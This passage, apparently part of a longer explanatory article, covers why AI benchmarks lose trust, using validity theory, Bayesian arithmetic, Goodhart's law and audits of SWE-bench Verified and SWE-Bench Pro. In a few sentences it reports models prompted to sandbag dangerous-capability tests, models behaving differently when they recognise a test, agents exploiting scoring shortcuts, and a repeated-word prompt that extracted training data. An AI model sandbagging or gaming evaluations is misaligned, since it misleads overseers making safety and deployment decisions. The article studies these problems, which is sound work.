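# How trusted AI evaluation metrics lose credibility after publicly disputed failures

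## What gives an evaluation metric authority, and what counts as a disputed failure

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system an input, applies a scoring rule to the output and records the result. Developers use evaluations to compare a new model with older ones and with competitors' models, and they consult the results before a release. Businesses look at the scores when they choose a product, and legislators have begun to write such tests into law. In everyday usage, "evaluation metric" means the score together with the tests that produced it.

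NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Public disputes have broken out over SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks; Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes; and, after the AI cyber-testing incidents of 2026, tests of how models behave.

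### From a task to a published claim

The smallest unit of an evaluation is the task, a single problem with a defined input and standard of success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls one attempt at a task a trial and the logic that marks it a grader. The grader may be a program that compares the answer with a stored one, a second AI model that follows a marking guide, or a person. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing AI systems. An evaluation suite is a collection of tests that a developer or evaluator runs together, often before a release decision. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by benchmark score or user votes. The harness is the software that presents the tasks to a model, runs its answers and scores them.

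SWE-bench, a coding benchmark built from real software bugs, illustrates this sequence. The harness gives the model a bug report and a copy of the program's code, and the model edits the code. The harness then runs tests that were hidden from the model. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others already pass and should continue to pass. The model gets credit only if every test passes, and its score is the share of bugs it resolves.

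A model that has to open files and run commands works inside a scaffold, a program that passes its instructions to the tools and returns the results. Its score measures the model and scaffold together, even if the headline names only the model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one.

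*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A high score supports the claim that a model can do grade-school word problems. The claim that the model reasons well goes much further, and the paper calls for more clarity wherever readers extend the result that far.

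Most benchmarks are capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as intended when it has the chance to misbehave. Government evaluators use a related term, propensity evaluation, for tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways. The term appears in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

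In a capability evaluation, the tester tries to draw out the model's best performance, because a clumsy prompt can hide an ability, while a genuine success shows that the ability exists. In an alignment evaluation, the tester looks for misconduct, and even a hundred clean runs do not show what the model would do in an untested situation. The distinction is not always clear. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their scores on harmless ones. Because of this practice, called sandbagging, a low capability score can reflect the model's behaviour rather than a lack of ability.

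### Where a metric's authority comes from

Common use is the most basic source of a metric's authority, because a score means little without others to compare it with. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 benchmarks that appeared at least once in 61 reports from major developers. Only a few benchmarks become widely used. One was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes as a standard metric in announcements of leading models. Once competitors all report a score on a benchmark, a developer who omits it invites questions.

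A benchmark also gains authority from the standing of its makers. Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission, who reviewed about 100 critical studies, report that researchers at a few elite institutions introduced the dominant benchmarks. Chance matters too, since a benchmark that appears alongside a popular model can spread with it, whether or not its makers meant it as a standard. Most influential benchmarks first came out as preprints, without peer review, so a benchmark's prestige is weak evidence that anyone has checked its questions.

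A famous result can also give a benchmark authority. In *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), John Pavlus calls benchmarks the rulers of AI in both senses of the word. He traces the boom in deep learning to 2012, when an eight-layer neural network far outperformed other programs on the image benchmark ImageNet.

A metric's authority matters more when decisions depend on the score. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review of a coding benchmark, states that accurate measurement of capabilities matters for deployment and safety decisions, including those made under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. Under the April 2025 version of that framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently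 minimized the associated risks. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it reported that an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, had reviewed the models' test results and determined that neither reached High in any of the three tracked categories.

No single coding score settles a decision about a model's risk. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations behind one risk level. Even so, the direction of an error matters. A test that wrongly fails a model annoys a developer who wants to advertise the model's coding skill, but in a safety review the same error makes the model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

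Governments have also attached consequences to evaluation results. Eriksson and colleagues list several provisions of the European Union's AI Act that involve benchmarks, including the rules for classifying general-purpose models as posing systemic risks.

Finally, metrics are hard to replace. To produce the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three people labelling each one. A replacement also interrupts the record of results, because scores on the old and new tasks can't be compared directly. And it may never be widely used. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 3,765 benchmarks in which only a small minority reached wide adoption. These difficulties can keep a metric in use long after people have begun to doubt it.

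### Validity, reliability and credibility

Construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure, often goes unexamined. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of it. That figure includes all articles that offered evidence, whether or not their benchmarks were in fact valid.

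Reliability is the degree to which a repeated measurement gives the same result. Language models vary from run to run, so a single run can overstate or understate a system's performance. Anthropic's engineers calculate that an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

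A metric's credibility is how willing people are to rely on it, which may be more or less than its validity warrants.

An invented example shows how a metric can have some of reliability, validity and credibility without having all three. A bank chooses a customer-service model by its score on a multiple-choice quiz about lending rules. In nine questions out of ten, the right option happens to be the longest. A model that always picks the longest option scores 90% on every run, so the quiz is perfectly reliable, and the bank trusts it, but it isn't valid because the score doesn't measure knowledge of lending rules. Then a journalist publishes the trick. The quiz's makers rewrite the options, and the quiz becomes valid as its score begins to track real knowledge, but the bank no longer trusts it and ignores the score.

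### Five kinds of failure

Metrics fail in different places, and the place determines what evidence would expose the fault.

A false fail is a bad result for a system that did the task correctly, usually caused by a faulty task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. A company researcher then found that the grader penalized the answer 96.12 because the answer key had 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and used a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. Because both things changed at once, the whole increase cannot be attributed to the faulty tasks. The natural way to find such faults is an item audit, in which reviewers go through a benchmark's tasks one by one.

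Weak checks can produce a false pass, where a system scores well despite having the problem, or lacking the ability, that the test is meant to detect. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognize this and refuse. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

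Zhu and colleagues identify two conditions a benchmark must meet. Task validity means that a system can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that a positive result indicates a completed task. The empty agent's pass showed a flaw in task validity, because the agent didn't know any ticketing rules. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

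Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. An item audit can miss it, because the questions may be fair and the grading correct even though the model is recalling answers it appears to work out. Eriksson and colleagues recount a 2023 test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems that the site had added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later. That sharp break is hard to explain by difficulty alone. The standard defence is a held-out set of test tasks, kept secret so that developers cannot train on them.

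Selective reporting misleads readers without altering any individual score. A developer tries several prompts, settings or versions of a model and publishes the best result, which readers take for a typical one. Small changes in wording or formatting can shift scores considerably, so the developer may have widely different results to choose from. Outsiders can seldom check the results. In a study that Eriksson and colleagues cite, only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for replicating them. Exposing selective reporting requires records of what the developer ran but did not report.

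The remaining kind concerns conditions the test never covered. The score may be correct for everything the evaluators tried and still be a poor guide to use elsewhere, which measurement specialists call a problem of external validity. In 2023 researchers found that telling ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever made it output several megabytes of its training data, a weakness that existing safety tests had not caught. Whether this counts against a test depends on what its makers had claimed for it. A developer whose model behaved well on a list of prompts can accurately report that result, but claims too much by concluding that the model is safe.

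### Disputed failures and saturation

A disputed failure begins when someone publicly presents evidence that a metric gave a wrong or misleading result, and another party contests whether it did, why, or to what extent. A grading bug that everyone acknowledges and the makers fix is not a disputed failure. The parties often have interests of their own, though an interested critic may still be right. When OpenAI reported that SWE-bench Verified suffered from contamination, The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggested a possible strategic motive, since contamination can make a company's rivals look better than they are.

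A benchmark saturates when most leading systems score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish them. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. If the benchmark was valid, saturation means that models have mastered the task, so Akhtar and colleagues treat it as neutral. They use "stagnation" for cases where the top models have similar scores well below the maximum. Stagnation deserves more suspicion, because faulty tasks that no correct answer can pass produce the same plateau.

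Their saturation index compares the gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the statistical noise to be expected in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²)

Here SE is the standard error of the difference. S runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to SE. Akhtar and colleagues discount a test's size by taking its square root, so a benchmark of 400 tasks counts as 20. If the best model scores 95% on that benchmark and the fifth-best 93%, SE is about 7.5 percentage points and S is about 0.93, which they class as very high saturation.

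By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied showed high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on the discount. Counting all 400 tasks in full lowers S in the example to about 0.24, which they class as low. When the researchers made the same change for all the benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same class, but the ranking from most to least saturated barely moved, so the ranking is safer to rely on than the count. They also found no sign that secret test sets delay saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had one.

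### How a dispute can end

A dispute over a failure can end in four ways, and the lending quiz can illustrate each.

- Settled by evidence: the parties, or nearly all informed observers, come to accept one account of what went wrong. The quiz's makers give every option the same length and rerun the model, and its score drops from 90% to the level of guessing. Evidence can also settle a dispute in the metric's favour.
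- Confined to certain conditions: everyone accepts the failure as real, but its reach turns out, or is said, to be limited. The makers show that only one small model used the trick and that the other scores hold up. A confined failure of this kind needs evidence about the cases outside the boundary, since a defender of the metric has every reason to draw it tightly.
- Overtaken: users move to another metric before anyone has resolved the argument. The makers release a new quiz, the banks adopt it, and nobody reruns the old one. Retirement, a public decision to stop reporting or maintaining a benchmark, can bring this about, and it leaves the original charge neither proved nor refuted.
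- Left open: the metric stays in use and the disagreement persists, often because the decisive evidence is private. The makers decline to release the questions, the critics stand by their analysis, and each bank decides for itself whom to believe.

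## Theory: how far one failure should lower trust, and why its cause stays disputed

Everyone who relies on a metric has to decide how much to keep trusting it while a failure is still in dispute. Probability theory can turn that decision into simple arithmetic, but one of the inputs is the cause of the failure, which is usually what the parties disagree about.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that one model in ten has a severe flaw. A safety test catches the flaw in 90% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm on 5% of the models that don't. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the flaw and the test misses 10 of them. Of the 900 sound models, 855 pass. A clean result therefore puts a model in a group of 865 that contains 10 flawed ones, and the chance of a flaw falls from 10% to about 1.2%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives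 the same figure directly:

P(flaw | clean) = (0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.012

If the test catches only 50% of flawed models, 50 of them pass, and the chance of a flaw after a clean result is 50 in 905, or about 5.5%. That is nearly five times the risk, but a buyer would see the same clean result in both cases and so has to learn the catch rate from another source.

Alarms are less affected, with 90 of 135 genuine (67%) under the stronger test and 50 of 95 (53%) under the weaker one. Evidence that a test misses flaws should therefore lower trust in its clean results much more than in its alarms. Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it than in ordinary use, so a clean result from such a model is weaker evidence.

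### One miss, several explanations

In practice nobody knows the catch rate exactly. Statisticians often describe belief about an unknown rate with a Beta distribution, which works like a record of past cases. Beta(9,1) corresponds to nine catches and one miss, and its mean is 9/10, or 0.90. If the test then misses another flaw, the distribution becomes Beta(9,2) and its mean falls to 9/11, or about 0.82.

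The length of the record matters as much as the mean. Someone whose belief rests on 90 catches and 10 misses also starts at 0.90, but one more miss lowers that only to 0.89. Two observers can therefore reasonably lose different amounts of confidence after the same news.

Now suppose the test's makers reply that the miss was outside the test's scope. For example, they may have built it for short conversations, while the flaw appeared only after the model had worked alone for several days. If they are right, the test's record on short conversations stands, and the mean stays at 0.90. An observer who thinks each side is equally likely to be right will average the two figures, which gives about 0.86. The table shows what the next clean result would mean under each view, with the prior chance of a flaw and the false-alarm rate unchanged.

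| View of the miss | Expected catch rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| The test failed within its scope | 0.82 | 2.1% |
| Even chance of either explanation | 0.86 | 1.6% |
| The flaw lay outside the scope, and such flaws don't concern this user | 0.90 | 1.2% |
| The flaw lay outside the scope, as do a fifth of the severe flaws this user faces | 0.72 | 3.2% |

The same miss is consistent with all four rows of the table, so how much credibility the test loses depends on the argument over the cause. The last row also shows that the makers' defence can preserve the test's credibility without helping the user. A test that catches 90% of the flaws within its scope, and none of the fifth outside it, catches 72% overall, which leaves this user worse off than an ordinary miss would have. Some causes would damage credibility more than any in the table. If a bug had disabled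 half of the test's checks and caused the miss, the old record would no longer describe the test, and the right comparison might be the 50% catch rate and its 5.5%.

Earlier trust also affects which explanation looks likely. Suppose a flaw was equally likely to lie inside or outside the test's scope, and the test misses everything outside it. Someone who believes the test catches 90% of flaws within its scope should put the odds at ten to one that the missed flaw lay outside, while someone who believes it catches half should put them at two to one. The test's admirers therefore have more reason than its sceptics to accept the makers' excuse that the flaw was out of scope, and the miss does little to reduce the disagreement between the two groups.

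### Why a bad result does not identify its cause

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (usually cited in its 1914 edition) that a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with assumptions about the instruments and surrounding conditions. A failed prediction therefore shows that something in the group is wrong, but not which part. Duhem's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts it, was Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that it would travel faster in water than in air, and Foucault found the opposite. Duhem argued that this counted against the particle theorists' whole system, and that they could have kept the particles and changed some other assumption.

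W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge in his 1951 essay *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. He held that we test our beliefs against experience together, as a connected web, and that a person can keep any one of them "come what may" by making large enough changes to the others.

An AI evaluation result likewise tests the model, the task, the harness and the scoring together. When a coding model fails a task, the failed run alone is not enough to tell whether the model lacked the skill, the task description omitted a requirement, the harness stopped the run too early, or the hidden tests rejected a valid solution.

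Blaming another part of the system can be good science. When Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When the theory also failed for Mercury, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit. In both cases, other astronomers could look for the proposed planet. A benchmark's defender who blames the harness can also make the explanation testable by naming the fault and rerunning the test without it.

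The main reply to Quine came from the philosopher Larry Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laudan argued that radical conclusions about the limits of evidence depend on conflating weak and strong versions of the underdetermination claim. A reference article, *Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis*, notes that evidence may make a theory probable even if it can't prove it. Quine accepted that many possible revisions would be absurd, but he thought people choose among revisions because they prefer simplicity and small changes. For most benchmark disputes Laudan's reply seems enough, because further tests can make one explanation much more likely than its rivals. But it assumes that someone can run those tests, and outsiders often can't when the model and the logs are private.

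A study of image recognition shows how researchers can narrow down the cause. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images. They followed the original procedures closely, down to the photo-sharing site and the instructions to the people who labelled the pictures. Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate L into three parts:

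L(S) − L(S′) = (L(S) − L(D)) + (L(D) − L(D′)) + (L(D′) − L(S′))

S is the old test set and S′ the new one, and D and D′ are the populations of images they were drawn from. The first part measures how much developers had tuned their models to the old test, the second measures the difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third is due to chance.

Chance was too small to matter, since with 10,000 new images even a 99.99% confidence interval extends only about 2 points either way. The effect of tuning can't be separated from the effect of harder images by looking at a single model, so the researchers compared many models from different years. Later models had undergone more rounds of tuning. If tuning explained the drop, their advantage should have shrunk on the new images, but it grew. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. The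 researchers also recovered the original scores almost exactly when they kept only the easiest of the new images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. As Duhem would have expected, the inference still depends on another assumption, that later models had more tuning, but few people would dispute that assumption.

More data will not settle every dispute, because the parties may disagree about what to measure, as they do when they use incompatible criteria of fairness.

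### When the measuring instrument is itself in dispute

People naturally check a disputed test with another test, which can be disputed in turn. The sociologist Harry Collins called this the experimenter's regress in *Changing Order* (1985). Collins had studied the physicist Joseph Weber, who reported in the late 1960s that large metal bars had picked up gravitational waves. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. They needed to know whether there were waves to detect before they could tell whether their detectors worked, and they needed a working detector to find that out.

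Physicists normally escape such circles by calibration, in which they feed an instrument a known signal and see whether it responds. In this case they sent electrostatic pulses into the bars. Collins replies that calibration did not have to end the argument, because Weber could have held out longer by denying that a pulse acts on a bar as a gravitational wave would.

The main critic was Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of science, who replied in 1994 with *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*. In *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he maintains that the gravitational-wave case is not typical and that the substitute signal is adequate in most experiments. He also thought the outcome was more than a social agreement. According to an account in Nautilus, Weber's critics had specific objections, including one about data taken four hours apart, and by 1975 physicists agreed that Weber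 had not substantiated his claim. Collins has since denied arguing that the critics behaved irrationally or that replication is impossible. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) finds common ground between Collins and Franklin: the experiments alone may not have been enough to settle the dispute, but physicists had good reasons to find some of the experts more credible than others.

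AI evaluators face the regress whenever they ask whether a test catches a hidden problem, because they need models they already know have the problem. They can calibrate the test by making such models. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, calibrated a check for contamination. The check compares a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on paraphrases, because a model that has memorized a question should do better on the original wording. They tried it on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on leaked test questions. In the standard version of the leak, the models scored an average of about 19 percentage points higher on the original wording, after an adjustment for the paraphrases being harder, and the check flagged six of the eight models. It flagged neither of the two control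 models, which had seen only legitimate training questions, but two controls are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms well.

The check missed all eight models that had trained on the paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng needed another test, a set of newly written questions, to expose them. As Collins would predict, a determined critic could still object that every contaminated model was a version of one small system, Llama-2-7b, and that deliberate training on one benchmark may not resemble an accidental leak. Franklin would ask whether the critic has any evidence that the difference matters.

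### Goodhart's law

Some failures are caused by how the metric is used. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

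Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a score equals true quality plus random error, whoever picks the highest score also picks a favourable error. Suppose true skill varies among models with a standard deviation of 6 points, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and both follow a bell curve. A model that scores 10 points above average is then expected to be only 8 points above average in true skill (10 × 36/(36 + 9)). In the ImageNet study, the model with the best original score, 82.9%, came third on the new images, and the model originally in fourth place came first. Fractions of a point separated them both times, so luck could easily have decided the original winner. Developers who publish only their best result benefit from the same effect.

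In extremal Goodhart, the score relates to quality differently at the extremes than in the ordinary range. ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark made of images that earlier models got wrong, is an example. On most image tests, a wrong answer usually means the model misread the picture, but many images chosen for difficulty are there because their labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) checked the half of the benchmark that comes from ImageNet and found that about half of the best model's errors were on images for which none of the accepted answers was correct. A developer who keeps trying to eliminate those errors is partly training a model to reproduce labeling mistakes. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change is abrupt as optimization increases.

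Causal Goodhart happens when the person relying on a measure intervenes in a way that breaks its link with the goal. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that could have this effect. The researchers compare web documents with benchmark questions, train a classifier to score every document by its similarity to them, and keep the highest-scoring documents as training text. The method does not have to copy any questions, and even the best-matched documents were only moderately similar to the benchmark examples. The model may well learn something useful from such text, but a benchmark tests a few skills as a guide to many, so a developer who selects text for the tested skills can raise the score without improving the other skills as much.

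Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in India who paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. An AI agent that receives credit for a high score can similarly exploit a shortcut instead of doing the work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures this by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks.

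El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimizing a metric depends on how often the gap between the metric and the goal is very large. A higher score continues to indicate higher quality if large gaps are rare enough, but if they are common, the highest scores reflect mostly error. Further optimization is then either useless for the goal or harmful to it, which they call the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, respectively. Few evaluators know which case they are in, because they have seldom seen large gaps.

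### Rankings that survive wrong scores

Goodhart's law suggests that ImageNet should have failed, because researchers competed on the same public test images for about a decade. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but still holds that they worked. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay on the institute's website, he argues that their scientific value lies in ranking models. Absolute scores often fail to carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the models' ranking often stays the same.

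The re-collected ImageNet test is strong evidence for this. The accuracy of ResNet-152, a widely used model, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, but it stayed in 21st place. AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th. The old scores were therefore a reliable way to choose between the two models, but as a forecast of ResNet-152's accuracy on the new test, the old score was 11 points too high.

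Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, went further and made a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could. It has 1,000 different, arbitrary categories with 1,000 pictures each. Software matched pictures from the web to categories by their captions, with many errors and no human checking. The researchers trained nine well-known model designs on it from scratch, with an equal tuning budget for each. Accuracy ranged from roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine ranked in the same order. However, designs spread over about a decade are easier to rank than close competitors, and Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge an earlier study in which rankings did not carry over cleanly to some smaller datasets.

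Corrected labels have a similar effect. When *Hard or Mislabeled?* accepted the right answers as well as the original ones, the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5% on the ImageNet half of the benchmark. The old and new rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, which means they agreed on the order of about 95% of model pairs.

Contamination can also leave the ranking intact if it helps all models about equally. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public language models on four benchmarks, first with the original questions and then with paraphrases. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The models date from Llama 3 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

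The argument fails when an error favours some models over others. When Xiao and Cheng replaced the questions in GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, with paraphrases, one of the deliberately contaminated models fell 17 places. They also simulated giving half the models an unfair advantage on half the questions, and the ranking began to change meaningfully when that advantage reached about 16 percentage points. Most public models were far below this level, but Qwen1.5-110B-Chat reached it on GSM8K.

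Uneven preparation is a more common problem and can occur without leaked questions. Language models are trained on different and often secret collections of text, so one may have had much more training than another on a type of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that this may explain the apparent superiority of some model families. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks. With the models as released, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means that they ranked about a quarter of model pairs in opposite orders. Even the two mathematics benchmarks reached only 0.55, although tests of similar abilities should give similar results, an expectation that Bean and colleagues call convergent validity.

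The researchers then gave every model the same practice material for each benchmark before testing it. The average rose to 0.76, and the figure for mathematics to 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement with a method that needs no separate set of practice questions. But equal preparation requires the ability to train each model, and it measures what a model could do after practice, while most buyers want to know what the released model can do.

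Hardt notes that adding weak models to a popular leaderboard that combines many benchmarks can change the ranking of the top models. He compares such leaderboards to elections, in which no method of combining votes is free of defects.

A correct ranking also doesn't help when a decision depends on a fixed level, such as OpenAI's "High" capability threshold. If faulty tasks lower every model's score by eight points, the ranking stays correct, but a model that belongs above the threshold may appear below it.

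## Audits of test questions: the SWE-bench benchmarks and others

The most direct way to learn how many of a benchmark's tasks are faulty is to read them. OpenAI organized three such audits of the SWE-bench family of coding benchmarks between 2024 and 2026. It released a repaired version after the first, dropped that version in favor of another company's replacement after the second, and withdrew its support for the replacement after the third.

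### How a bug fix becomes a test

Researchers at Princeton University released SWE-bench in 2023. They built its tasks from bug fixes in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report bugs. Each fix included both new code and tests for it. The bug report became the task description, the programmer's code became the reference solution (the "gold patch"), and the programmer's tests became the hidden grader.

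This method yields realistic tasks, but the programmers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, and they had sometimes settled its details in discussions that the model is not given. In an example that OpenAI published in 2024, a user of the scikit-learn library reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting. The project's developers decided to phase the setting out, and the hidden test checks for a warning in the exact words they chose. The bug report doesn't mention a warning, so a model that only makes the setting work fails the task.

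OpenAI and the SWE-bench team tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three developers reviewed each task and rated its faults from 0 to 3, and a rating of 2 or more from any of them disqualified it. At least one developer objected to the description in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%, and the screening removed 68.3% of all tasks. About 540 tasks remained, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Easier tasks may explain part of that rise, but scores also rose among tasks the developers had judged equally hard, which is consistent with the screening having removed impossible ones.

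### The February 2026 audit of Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

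In 49 of the 82, the tests required details of the code that the description never mentioned. One task, from the Python code checker pylint, is to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that the diagrams take account of type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a function expects. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears in the original fix but not in the description. If a model solves the problem correctly but uses another name, the tests crash before checking its solution.

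In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for work that the description didn't mention. In one, a contributor to the mathematics library sympy had fixed three bugs in one function with a single submission. The task description covers only one bug, in which the function misses a root of certain equations, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described bug correctly but fail the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

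All 82 had passed the 2024 screening, which removed any question that even one of three reviewers seriously objected to. Either the earlier reviewers missed many flaws or the later ones applied a stricter standard.

The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, although The Decoder reported the 59.4% figure as a share of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has described Verified's error rate as relatively low. A 16% error rate matters a great deal when the leading models are a few points apart, but much less when one model scores 40% and another 80%.

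Models can pass many of the 82 faulty tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company had identified as almost impossible, and an Anthropic model later reached 93.9% on Verified, which required passing more than 50 of the 82. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The model with the earlier top score of 80.9% would then have solved about 97% of the sound tasks, which would explain why progress had slowed. If that model passed 31 of the 82, it solved only about 89% of the sound tasks.

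Some of these passes may be guesses, since OpenAI acknowledges that a model might come up with the name get_annotation on its own. But OpenAI mainly attributes the passes to memorization, because the leading models it probed could reproduce parts of the original fixes. The company stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended that other developers use SWE-Bench Pro.

SWE-bench's creators had accepted in 2024 that many of the original tasks were faulty, and two of them coauthored the announcement of SWE-bench Verified. Contamination is more disputed. Press (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, rejected the claim that public data makes such benchmarks invalid, arguing that models score close to zero on them at first and so can't have memorized the answers. Those low scores are good evidence that exposure to public code was not enough for early models to solve the tasks. They are weaker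 evidence about models from 2026, and they have no bearing on the problem of tests that reject correct code.

### SWE-Bench Pro, from endorsement to retraction

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a substantially harder benchmark built on SWE-bench's best practices. The average reference solution changes 107 lines of code in four files, according to the benchmark's web page (Scale Labs, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held out and 276 come from the private code of startups. Where a bug report was vague, Scale's experts kept the task and added a list of requirements, sometimes with a description of the interface. Human reviewers also checked that the tests were relevant and gave consistent results.

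Scale had therefore anticipated many of OpenAI's complaints. Bing Liu, Scale's head of research and a coauthor of Pro, told Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*, that the limitations of Verified were "core motivations" for building Pro. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also adopted Pro for its public dashboard, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the setup.

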